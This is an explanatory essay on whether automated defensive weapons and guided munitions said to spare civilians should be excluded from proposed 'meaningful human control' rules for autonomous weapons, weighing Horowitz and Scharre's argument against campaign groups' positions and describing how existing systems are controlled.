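# Whether Weapons That Reduce Civilian Casualties Should Be Excluded from Meaningful Human Control Requirements

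## Weapons that select targets and the demand for human control

Many warships carry automated guns that shoot down incoming missiles. An attack can come with too little warning for a sailor to approve each shot, so the gun fires without that approval, under rules that commanders set beforehand. Someone decides to switch it on, and an operator watches it and can switch it off. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences that work this way, on ships, on vehicles and around ground bases. Such defences had existed for decades by then, and few people had questioned their legality.

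Many governments and campaign groups now want an international rule requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules that preserve such control. The ship's gun is hard to fit into such a rule. Campaigners object to machines picking targets, and no person picks the individual missiles the gun fires at, yet navies use it with little controversy. Some automated and guided weapons may also spare civilians whom a cruder weapon would kill. Whether a rule on human control should leave out weapons like these depends partly on facts about the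 weapons and partly on what "leave out" means.

### Which weapons the term covers

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it, and to select one is to decide which particular object to attack. A ship's gun set to fire at incoming missiles is autonomous because the crew has not selected the particular missiles it will attack. It counts as autonomous even if a sailor can switch it off, since the directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though a computer steers it.

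The philosophers Lundgren and Wood, in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), call this the standard view and say that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch use much the same idea. They point out that it is broad enough to cover landmines, missile interceptors, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. All of these have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, has arguably met the Pentagon's definition since the early 1990s.

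Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad for most purposes, though perhaps good enough for setting basic norms about control. Read literally, it even covers a trained combat dog. The definition is also hard to apply to weapons that could act alone but whose users do not let them. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. Just Security treats it as a semi-autonomous weapon in practice, because autonomy depends partly on what an armed force permits. The American wording may change, since by July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

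Exclusion is an issue only because the definition is so broad. Campaigners mostly worry about future weapons, but a rule that used the Pentagon's definition would also cover a good deal of equipment that armed forces bought a generation ago.

### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon, including new ones. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require the people who plan an attack to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that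 keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. The fullest written version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States and Turkey, among others, have not ratified.

All three rules bind people. In a 2016 background paper, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, the British campaign group Article 36 wrote, "Machines don't apply legal rules". Software that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process, and a commander must judge in advance whether that process will produce a lawful attack. Likewise, before any missile appears, the officer who switches on the ship's gun must consider whether something harmless could trigger it and who might be under the debris.

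### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. In Horowitz and Scharre's summary, the paper set out three requirements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

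By 2016 the group Article 36 was deriving the demand from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any real sense. The group concluded that human control is necessary and must reach some threshold. The word "meaningful" refers to that threshold but doesn't specify where it lies, which is why critics call the phrase vague. Article 36 answers that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments defined what they required. The US choice of "appropriate" supports this answer. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and US diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the expression vague on purpose because the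 right level changes with the circumstances.

The group also argues that IHL requires human judgement about each "attack". An attack may strike several objects, but it must be limited in space and time. Otherwise, a commander could approve an entire campaign in one decision without examining the unlawful strikes within it. A weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for days would move the law towards allowing this. This is a serious objection to long-range, long-running weapons, but a much weaker one to a gun that fires only at objects flying towards one ship, and only while the crew leaves it on.

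Horowitz and Scharre found three purposes behind the calls for meaningful human control.

Accountability is the concern raised most often. If a weapon that normally complies with the law malfunctions and kills the wrong people, there may be nobody to hold responsible for the deaths, because no operator, engineer or commander chose those targets.

Moral responsibility is a separate concern that would remain even if the courts could always find a defendant. Weighing expected civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, and some writers hold that a human should make it even if a machine could reach lawful results.

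Controllability is a safety concern because an autonomous weapon that fails could keep selecting and attacking wrong targets in large numbers, while a soldier's mistake with a rifle does limited harm. Armed forces seldom want weapons they cannot control, but Horowitz and Scharre think fear of falling behind a rival could push them to accept the risk.

People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" also disagree about its relation to existing law. Some regard human control only as a principle of design and use that helps commanders obey IHL. Others regard it as a separate duty, so that a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be unlawful for lack of control. Horowitz and Scharre take neither side. The disagreement matters for a weapon that protects civilians, because evidence that it helps its users comply with the law is highly relevant under the first view but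 doesn't show that the weapon meets the separate requirement under the second.

### The forum in Geneva

Governments negotiate about these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to JURIST. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most others support. The parties first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014. Since 2016 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled the work, with state delegations negotiating and the ICRC, campaigners and academics contributing.

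The group's most recent round ran from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026, its chair told delegates that the group had held 30 days of formal meetings and that delegations had revised a draft text over two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The group had adopted the result by consensus on September 4. In November, the treaty's members gave the group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, but they did not decide what legal force it would have.

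### What it could mean to exclude a weapon

If such an instrument requires human control and its drafters want navies to keep the ship's gun, they could write it in at least three ways.

They could define autonomous weapons to leave out the gun, for instance by covering only weapons that attack people, or by naming missile defences as an exception. Under such a scope exclusion, IHL would still govern the gun, as it governs a rifle, but the special rules on autonomous weapons would not. This would remove much more than the requirement for human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), also called for realistic testing, understandable displays, operator training and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. The same draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain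 types of systems".

Scope exclusions already exist in national policy. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, although a mine fits the wording of its definition of an autonomous weapon. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in 2017. It reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared on that basis that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that the wording seems made to support the declaration. Their criticism shows a general weakness of scope exclusions, which is that a government can meet an obligation by redescribing its weapons without changing how it uses them.

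An exemption is narrower because it waives only the requirement of human control. The gun stays inside the definition, and the navy must still test it and train its crew. Drafters would have to say which weapons qualify. One possible test is a record of reducing civilian casualties, and somebody would have to judge whether a given weapon passes it. Drafters who grant an exemption also concede that the crew does not control the gun to the standard the rule sets for everyone else.

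Or the drafters could define human control so that what the crew already does is enough. Horowitz and Scharre argue for this accommodating definition. They object to definitions that would rule out weapons now in uncontroversial use, including some that make civilian casualties less likely, but they do not ask for those weapons to be exempt from the requirement. Under their definition, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful, and have effective control through thorough testing and training. They believe that the people who run automated ship defences already meet this standard by setting the system's rules, deciding to activate it and supervising it.

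Under an accommodating definition, unlike the other two routes, the same gun can comply one day and fail the next, because the definition covers people and circumstances as well as hardware. A trained crew on the open sea that knew what traffic was around it would satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. An untrained crew would not, nor would a crew that left the gun on automatic near a busy air route without knowing what was flying there. If the drafters had instead excluded or exempted the gun by type, neither lapse would breach the rule on human control. However, if drafters make an accommodating definition loose enough to fit every weapon now in service, it may also fit the next generation and restrain nobody.

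Much of the dispute conflates these three things, and the wording of some proposals makes that easy to do. Article 36 suggested in 2016 that states define lethal autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy "and without the necessary forms of human control". Under that definition, a gun whose crew controls it adequately is not an autonomous weapon. A generous definition of control therefore excludes more weapons from the rules altogether, including the rules on testing and training.

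Governments draw broader conclusions. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 meeting, Russia's delegate spoke of the humanitarian advantages of autonomous weapons, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. This position uses a benefit that some weapons may have to justify letting states decide how to control all of them. Horowitz and Scharre's argument does not support that step. They claim that crews of the accepted weapons already exercise meaningful control, so a government that relies on their argument has to show that its own crews do too.

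## The argument that a definition must fit weapons already in accepted use

Horowitz and Scharre put their case for an accommodating definition in two sentences of the 2015 paper. As a list of premises, the argument is this:

1. Armed forces use some weapons today without controversy.
2. Some of those weapons make civilian casualties less likely.
3. A definition of human control that rules those weapons out is impractical, and governments are unlikely to adopt it.
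4. Since campaigners worry mostly about future weapons, such a definition probably also misses what is new about autonomy.

Therefore a usable definition of human control has to let the accepted weapons pass.

The remark about casualties is an aside in the original sentence, and the argument doesn't depend on it. The paper doesn't name the weapons it refers to, but the same two writers had been more specific a few months earlier. In *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2014) accused some activists of pushing to ban precision-guided munitions, the bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves to a chosen target. Scharre and Horowitz credited these munitions with dramatically reducing civilian casualties over six decades.

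Unlike the ship's gun, a guided bomb normally strikes a target that a person has picked, so it is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Guided bombs come into the argument because many of the campaigners whom Horowitz and Scharre were answering wanted to require human control for all weapons. If drafters apply the requirement only to weapons that select their own targets, it will not cover most guided bombs, and the claim about civilian casualties will have to rest on missile defences and a few other systems.

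### The standard that Horowitz and Scharre attacked

Their main target was a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars and campaigners. Denise Garcia read out the group's statement in Geneva on 14 May 2014, during the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. ICRAC (2014) gave three minimum conditions for meaningful control:

- Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must be in a position to notice anything that has changed since the planning stage and respond to it.
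- That person must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm could follow.
- There must be a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

In response to the demand for full awareness, Horowitz and Scharre argue that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. In response to the demand for a means of aborting, they argue that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Only advanced modern weapons have let commanders redirect or abort a projectile in flight. Scharre had made the point more bluntly in July 2014 in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, writing that a strict reading of the conditions would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention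 of the catapult".

The 2015 paper contains the material for an answer to the demand for time to deliberate, though neither piece answers it directly. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian, yet few people would say the soldier lacks control of the rifle.

These replies are good objections to ICRAC's wording, because no commander has ever had full awareness of a target area and it is odd to set a minimum that nobody has met. They answer the concern behind the wording less well. Someone who throws a rock has chosen its target, and the rock lands a second or two later, before much can change. A weapon that searches an area for hours may encounter people and vehicles that were not there at launch, so being unable to stop it matters much more.

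Article 36 built its 2016 proposal around that difference. The group argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger search area or a longer search means less human control, and that a weapon that operates for a long time may need some means of timely intervention. Such a rule would not restrict the catapult but would restrict the long-range searching weapon. Horowitz and Scharre reject any general requirement that operators be able to abort an attack, which they consider infeasible and unprecedented in warfare. They don't discuss a requirement that becomes stricter for longer attacks, though they include time limits among the design measures that help operators keep control.

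### "Adequate" information and the light bulb

Horowitz and Scharre were more sympathetic to Article 36, the campaign group that had coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Its *Killer Robots* (2013) required "adequate" information, whereas ICRAC would later require "full" awareness. The information had to cover the target's surroundings, the weapon's effects, the objectives of the mission and the reason for proposing any specific object as a target.

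Horowitz and Scharre adopt the word "adequate" and say that a person has adequate information when they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful. No single person has to know everything. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target relies on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who approved it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

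However, Article 36's list is more demanding than its adjective. An operator can know why a machine has proposed a specific object only if the machine makes the proposal before it fires. The crew of a ship's gun in automatic mode has a different kind of knowledge, since it knows beforehand what kinds of object will trigger the gun. Horowitz and Scharre seem aware of the problem, since they say both groups' information standards may be unrealistic.

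To show why control needs some information, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who is told to press a button every time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person takes a positive action to fire it, but would do the same whether the target was an ambulance or a tank. Horowitz and Scharre credit the case to *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) by Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded ICRAC. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) has a close variant. So people on both sides of the dispute accept that pressing a button is not enough for control.

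Horowitz and Scharre's opposite extreme is someone who kills an enemy with a sword, an axe or bare hands. Most modern attacks fall between the two. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range acts entirely on information from sensors and computers, like the person with the button. But in their account, the pilot also draws on other knowledge about the missile, the possible targets and the general situation to judge whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate.

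If approving each shot gives no real control unless the operator understands what they are approving, as the case suggests, then a crew that thinks carefully before switching on the ship's automatic gun may have more control than an operator who approves every shot on cue. But requiring understanding also makes compliance hard to check. An operator who has all the pilot's information but habitually fires whenever the screen recommends it is in much the same position as the person with the button, and an inspector who looks only at the equipment cannot tell that operator from one who considers each shot.

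### Their own definition

Horowitz and Scharre derive their definition from how people use weapons now. Their examples are soldiers clearing a building, pilots attacking aircraft and ground targets, ships firing missiles and torpedoes beyond the horizon, and crews supervising automatic defences. They take three components from what these uses have in common: informed decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and effective control through design, testing and training.

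The requirements about decisions and information are meant to keep people legally accountable and morally responsible for attacks. The requirement about design, testing and training concerns safety. For this requirement, the paper borrows from the Pentagon's directive, which calls for safety features in hardware and software, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, displays that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and protection against tampering and cyberattack.

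The definition does not require a person to approve each target or to be able to stop a weapon after launch, which is why the missile defences satisfy it. It also does not specify who must make the informed decision. Horowitz and Scharre list this among the questions they have not settled. It could be the officer who orders a particular attack, or a much more senior one who sets the rules of engagement for a whole operation.

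In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 hold that humans must exercise control at the tactical level, over each attack, and that decisions by more senior commanders cannot replace it. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. For a gun that defends one ship, this approach and the 2015 definition may well give the same answer. They differ over a weapon that a general releases for a week across a whole front. Under Roff and Moyes's approach, the general's decision cannot supply the control that each attack needs, while the 2015 definition might allow the weapon because it leaves the required level of control open.

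### Whether campaigners wanted to ban the accepted weapons

An argument against outlawing missile defences has little force if nobody proposed to outlaw them. The best-known early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons was *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report had a separate category, "automatic weapons defense systems", for equipment that senses incoming munitions and automatically responds to neutralise them. Its examples included the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships, and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor.

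Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) indicated that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover defensive systems already in use. The organisation and the clinic "do not envision them falling under the definition" because these systems run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would operate more freely and be harder to control. Human Rights Watch noted that its position paralleled the Pentagon's lighter rules for these systems. The campaigners themselves had therefore proposed a scope exclusion almost two years before Horowitz and Scharre's paper.

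This tolerance had limits. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so weak that the human was effectively out of the loop. Common Dreams (2015) reported that in April 2015 the group was still calling Iron Dome and the Phalanx "precursors" of killer robots, which suggests that it worried about where the technology was heading.

The ICRAC statement that contains the three conditions also discusses Mantis, Phalanx and C-RAM, which defend against incoming munitions. ICRAC described them as fixed systems that repeat a small set of defined actions in uncluttered surroundings, with a very low risk to civilians and constant supervision by people ready to shut them down. It said they "may be acceptable when used defensively against military objects", but urged caution about expanding their role. Horowitz and Scharre quote the conditions but omit this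 passage.

ICRAC evidently did not set out to ban the ship's gun, but its conditions would ban it if applied to each shot, since no sailor has time to deliberate about a missile that is seconds away. ICRAC could have avoided the problem by saying that the conditions apply only to fully autonomous weapons, or that the relevant decision is the one to switch the gun on, but it said neither. Horowitz and Scharre therefore caught a real drafting error. In 2014 they also accused activists of pushing to ban precision-guided munitions. ICRAC's wording could be read to imply such a ban, because many guided bombs can't be aborted after release, but neither ICRAC nor Human Rights Watch asked for one.

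Article 36 was the least willing of the three groups to accept existing weapons without scrutiny. In a 2013 paper, it acknowledged that ships' anti-missile systems already attack automatically, and that their defenders call this lawful because operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the systems run. But it warned that without a definition of meaningful control, such weapons "risk a slippery slope" towards less human control. The group went further in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), saying that weapons which detect and engage targets "challenge MHC" (meaningful human control). It asked governments to bring concrete examples of how they manage such weapons to the next meeting.

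Human Rights Watch's exclusion has its own weakness, which Scharre had identified in 2014. It depends on distinguishing automatic machines from autonomous ones, and nobody knows how complex a machine has to be before it is "deciding" something. People also tend to move the line, as they did when they stopped regarding chess as a sign of intelligence once a computer could play it well. And a fairly simple weapon can still be dangerous. The American Patriot air-defence system, which most people would probably call automated, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. Scharre considered poor human understanding of how the system worked to be a major factor. Rules on autonomous weapons that excluded all automatic ones would not cover the Patriot.

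### A forecast about governments

A prediction that governments will not adopt a definition is no reason to think the definition is wrong, because governments might refuse to give up a weapon that they ought to give up. Horowitz and Scharre don't argue otherwise, and the relevant passage of their paper is headed "Practical considerations".

The prediction itself looks sound. Governments that own automatic defences have tended to understand human control in a way that covers those systems. In June 2013 a British minister, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), repeated the promise that weapons would always be under human control. The minister then acknowledged that some defensive systems can operate in automatic mode, but added that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters".

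Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) lists states that described human control as necessary at the 2015 meeting in Geneva. They include Chile, Germany, South Korea, South Africa and Spain, all of which are also on Horowitz and Scharre's list of countries with supervised automatic defences. It is hard to believe that these five states meant to condemn their own weapons.

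Even if Horowitz and Scharre are right that governments will insist on keeping the ship's gun, it doesn't follow that the definition must accommodate it. Drafters could satisfy those governments just as well by excluding the gun from the treaty's scope or by exempting it. A treaty could set a strict standard of human control, acknowledge that missile defences don't meet it, and allow them anyway because ships need protection. To show that the definition must fit these weapons, Horowitz and Scharre also need their further claim that the crews have meaningful control over them.

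Their best reply is that a rule protects nobody if the armed forces that matter stay outside it. The 30 countries on their list include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and in a forum that decides by consensus any one of them can block a text. A definition that military lawyers find absurd could also discredit the idea of human control before it is applied to the weapons that worry people most.

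Proponents of this argument also have a moral reply, based on the premise about civilian casualties. If banning a weapon would lead to more civilian deaths, that is a reason not to ban it, whatever governments think of it. But this reason applies only to weapons that do spare civilians, which requires evidence for each weapon. It does not support allowing a weapon merely because nobody has objected to it.

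### Acceptance can change

Anti-personnel mines were ordinary military equipment for most of the twentieth century. A mine goes off when someone steps on it, and the soldier who laid it does not choose who that is. In 1997 governments adopted a treaty banning these mines. It defines them as mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, so a charge that a soldier detonates on command remains lawful. In their 2016 paper, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic cite disarmament law as a precedent, arguing that it already prohibits several weapons that lack human control.

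If diplomats in 1970 had defined human control so that every weapon in uncontroversial use satisfied it, the anti-personnel mine would have met the definition. Campaigners against the mine would later have had to argue against the definition too.

Most of the world's governments gave up anti-personnel mines, which their armies had long used, so a ban on accepted weapons can win wide adoption. However, the negotiators had to work outside the CCW to get the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it.

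Horowitz and Scharre can reasonably answer that mines lost their acceptance because they killed and maimed large numbers of civilians, often years after the fighting had ended. Nobody has assembled a comparable record against the guns that defend ships. Their argument covers only weapons in use without controversy, so it no longer applies to a weapon once a serious controversy begins. The history of mines shows that acceptance can be lost, but it gives no particular reason to stop accepting missile defences.

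This answer depends heavily on whether people know enough to object. Article 36 (2014) gave the example of sensor-fused weapons, which search the area below them for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and fire at the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Neither the manufacturers nor the governments that field these weapons had published which civilian objects fit the target profile, or what tests they had done to find out. A weapon may therefore be uncontroversial only because its makers and users have not released data that could show it endangers civilians.

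### Whether the definition forbids anything

A more basic objection concerns method. Horowitz and Scharre survey how armed forces use weapons, identify the features those uses share, and call the result meaningful human control. Every practice in the survey must therefore meet the definition, and the only clear failure in the paper is the imaginary person with the light bulb.

In 2016, Roff and Moyes asked how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that "there are already limitations to levels of human control" in existing military systems. If current practice already falls short in places, a definition based on it will fall short in the same places.

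The British minister's remark is a good illustration, because setting a weapon's parameters is about the least a person could do. A test that requires only this would exclude no weapon. Article 36 had pointed out two months earlier that nobody imagines even a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human who sets some parameters for its mission.

The standard could also weaken over time. Article 36 feared in 2014 that claims of better sensors and software would lead armed forces to let weapons operate over wider areas and for longer, so that the idea of meaningful control would be "gradually eroded". The argument from accepted use does not prevent this, because it sets no cutoff date. A weapon that seems radical when it enters service may be routine ten years later, and the next definition would then have to fit it. Drafters could reduce the danger by accommodating only weapons in accepted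 use by a given year, although they would still have to decide whether an upgraded weapon is the same weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre can answer this objection because their definition applies to people and circumstances, so an accepted weapon can fail it if its crew is untrained or ill-informed. A footnote in their 2015 paper cites the Patriot shootdowns as a case in which a weapon hit the wrong targets and possibly no human was responsible. This example weakens their first premise, because the Patriot is the sort of established air defence that one might have expected to find among the uncontroversial weapons. But it also shows that the use of a real weapon can fail their definition.

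Their second answer is that any standard has to start somewhere, and campaigners also start from existing practice. Article 36 wrote that the controls on existing weapons provide "critical guidance" for new ones. But Article 36 wanted governments to explain and justify how they control the weapons they have, while Horowitz and Scharre assume that the explanation will be satisfactory.

The third answer, from Scharre's 2014 article, is that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to keep control. The US Navy once had a long-range missile that searched for Soviet ships by itself, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers told Scharre that the doctrine for using it had never been well understood, and that without a good idea of where the Soviet ships were, they would not have known where to fire it. The newest version of the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, had a person in the loop.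 Scharre saw no clear trend towards leaving humans out of the choice of targets, but expected enemy jamming to make militaries decide whether to do so, since a weapon that has lost its link to the operator must either do without new targets or find them alone.

One difficulty remains even if all three answers succeed. Horowitz and Scharre say they take no position on whether human control is a means of obeying the law of war or a separate duty. But their definition requires the operator to have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and they write early in the paper that human control should focus on helping to ensure compliance with international law. The definition therefore suits people who hold the first view, but it leaves out the demand that a human being personally decide on each killing, however lawful the machine's results.

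### What is new about autonomy

Like the catapult example, the claim that a strict definition misses what is new succeeds only in part. It works well against ICRAC's literal wording, because a test that slingshots and killer robots both fail doesn't help a diplomat understand what is wrong with the robots.

But a weapon can be troubling even if it has long been in accepted use. Scharre's article locates "the essence of the issue" in the transfer of target selection from humans to machines, which the supervised defences made decades ago. If that transfer is troubling in itself, a definition is right to include these older weapons. If it is harmless in their case, some other factor must distinguish them from the newer ones, and the 2015 paper does not identify it.

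Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) offered an answer. It noted that some weapons in service already make the final choice of target, and said that fully autonomous weapons would arrive when that ability was combined with greater autonomy of movement and operation. On this view, the ship's gun is tolerable because it stays with the ship and fires only at what comes towards it. That reasoning would not cover the same targeting software in a vehicle that roams through a town. A definition that included these limits could accept the gun because of them, rather than because navies are used to it.

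## How people control the automated weapons now in service

The user of an automated weapon may choose one aircraft to shoot at, or may choose only an area and a time. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sorts weapons by the person's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking particular targets. If a human is in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. If a human is on the loop, the weapon selects targets while a person watches and can halt it. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and nobody can monitor or stop it.

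These labels leave out how long people have to think and how much they know about the target. Both vary widely, even between weapons with the same label.

### A bomb sent to fixed coordinates

A satellite-guided bomb steers itself to a point on the map. People choose the target, work out its coordinates and enter them, and a pilot decides when to release the bomb. The onboard computer only does the steering. The basic kind has no sensor to detect what is at the target, so it will hit a bus that has stopped at those coordinates.

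When the target is a building, planners may have days to consider it, but their information starts to go out of date as soon as they stop watching. This matters little for a falling bomb. A cruise missile, however, can take several hours to reach its programmed point. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the operators who launched it may have no current view of the target just before impact. The operators rely on knowing what sort of target it is and on a general estimate of the risk to civilians there.

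Only some guided weapons let people stop an attack after launch. The Block IV Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, has a communications link that lets operators redirect it in flight. A laser-guided bomb flies towards a spot that an aircraft or troops on the ground mark with a laser, and they can shift the spot a little as the bomb falls. Many other guided weapons have no link, so nobody can stop them after launch.

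### A homing missile fired beyond visual range

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, even as a picture on a screen. Radar and a computer find the possible targets. Often within seconds, the pilot considers each one's altitude and speed, whether it answers an electronic signal that friendly aircraft recognise, and the surrounding situation, then decides whether to fire at that aircraft or group of aircraft.

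Some missiles lock on before launch, using data about the specific target. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on a sensor called a seeker, and home in on whatever matches their settings. These missiles carry no data about the specific aircraft the pilot wants to hit, so the pilot has to fire at a moment and in a direction that will leave only that aircraft in the seeker's view. In Scharre and Horowitz's example, the pilot cannot recall or control the missile after launch.

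Humans therefore choose the target partly because of tactics and partly because of the missile's limitations. The first guided munition, a German torpedo of the Second World War called the Wren, ran straight for 400 metres before it began to listen for a ship's propeller. Submarine crews had to find a ship first, because a torpedo fired into empty sea would have been wasted. A pilot must also find a target before firing a modern homing missile, because the missile has too little fuel and too narrow a view to search for one.

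With some munitions, people choose targets much less precisely. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small explosive charges over a group of vehicles, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. American forces used the weapon in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous because a person has selected the group. But charges released at a higher altitude can attack vehicles spread over 15 acres, and nobody has chosen which ones. Article 36's concern that sensor-fused weapons might mistake a tractor or a bus for a tank applies to anything else in that area.

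### A point defence

C-RAM is an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a Red Cross expert meeting held that year, includes a speaker's account of how crews use it. The commander activates and supervises the system, much as a ship's crew does with its gun. Its computer receives constant updates on the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set the zones in which the gun may fire. Once active, the system detects and tracks incoming munitions, selects among them and shoots. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to people below.

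Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job with interceptor missiles. Trophy, another Israeli system, protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radar picks up an approaching grenade or missile, and if the computer calculates that it will hit the vehicle, Trophy fires a burst of small metal balls at the munition.

These weapons act within seconds. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) wrote in *Losing control of our humanity* that Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome leave operators little meaningful control beyond switching them on and off. Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired ICRAC, and Maya Brehm was a consultant for Article 36. Their opponents Scharre and Horowitz concede much of this, accepting that the crew may be unable to prevent a first wrong shot and can only stop later ones. They add that the crew is beside the weapon and can disable the hardware by hand if the software fails or an enemy hacks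 it.

Participants at the Red Cross meeting asked whether such speeds left people enough time to intervene. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. Short periods reduce the number of mistakes the system could make, but they don't give the crew more time to catch one. Nearly all the human control therefore comes before the attack.

Scharre and Horowitz stress that armed forces have used these systems narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, under a crew's real-time supervision, and only against objects. Those objects include aircraft, which may carry civilians. Phalanx and Iron Dome mainly deal with munitions, but larger systems such as the American Patriot and Aegis also shoot at aircraft. The risk to civilian aircraft is one reason CNAS thinks it important that the crews of these larger systems can quickly return them to human control. A South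 Korean sentry gun may be an exception to the rule about firing only at objects. Some sources reported that it could fire at people by itself under supervision, while others said that a person had to authorise each shot.

The count of at least 30 countries with supervised defences comes from the same 2015 paper, and it is rough. It includes countries that were still developing a system. South Africa, for example, appears in the paper's appendix only as the country manufacturing a vehicle defence that had not yet entered service. The count may also have missed some owners, since the appendix puts the number of navies with Phalanx at 25 but names only 16 countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) charted the owners of automatic air defences, vehicle defences and robotic sentry guns separately. The philosopher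 Nathan Wood wrote in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that most of the world's navies use close-in defences against missiles. Thirty is therefore still a safe minimum, and the true number is probably higher.

### An anti-radiation missile

The crew fires the American HARM missile at an enemy radar they have selected, and the missile steers towards the radar's signal. The crew normally can't call it back after launch. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that nobody could sensibly use it to search a wide area, and they classify it as a homing munition with a human in the loop.

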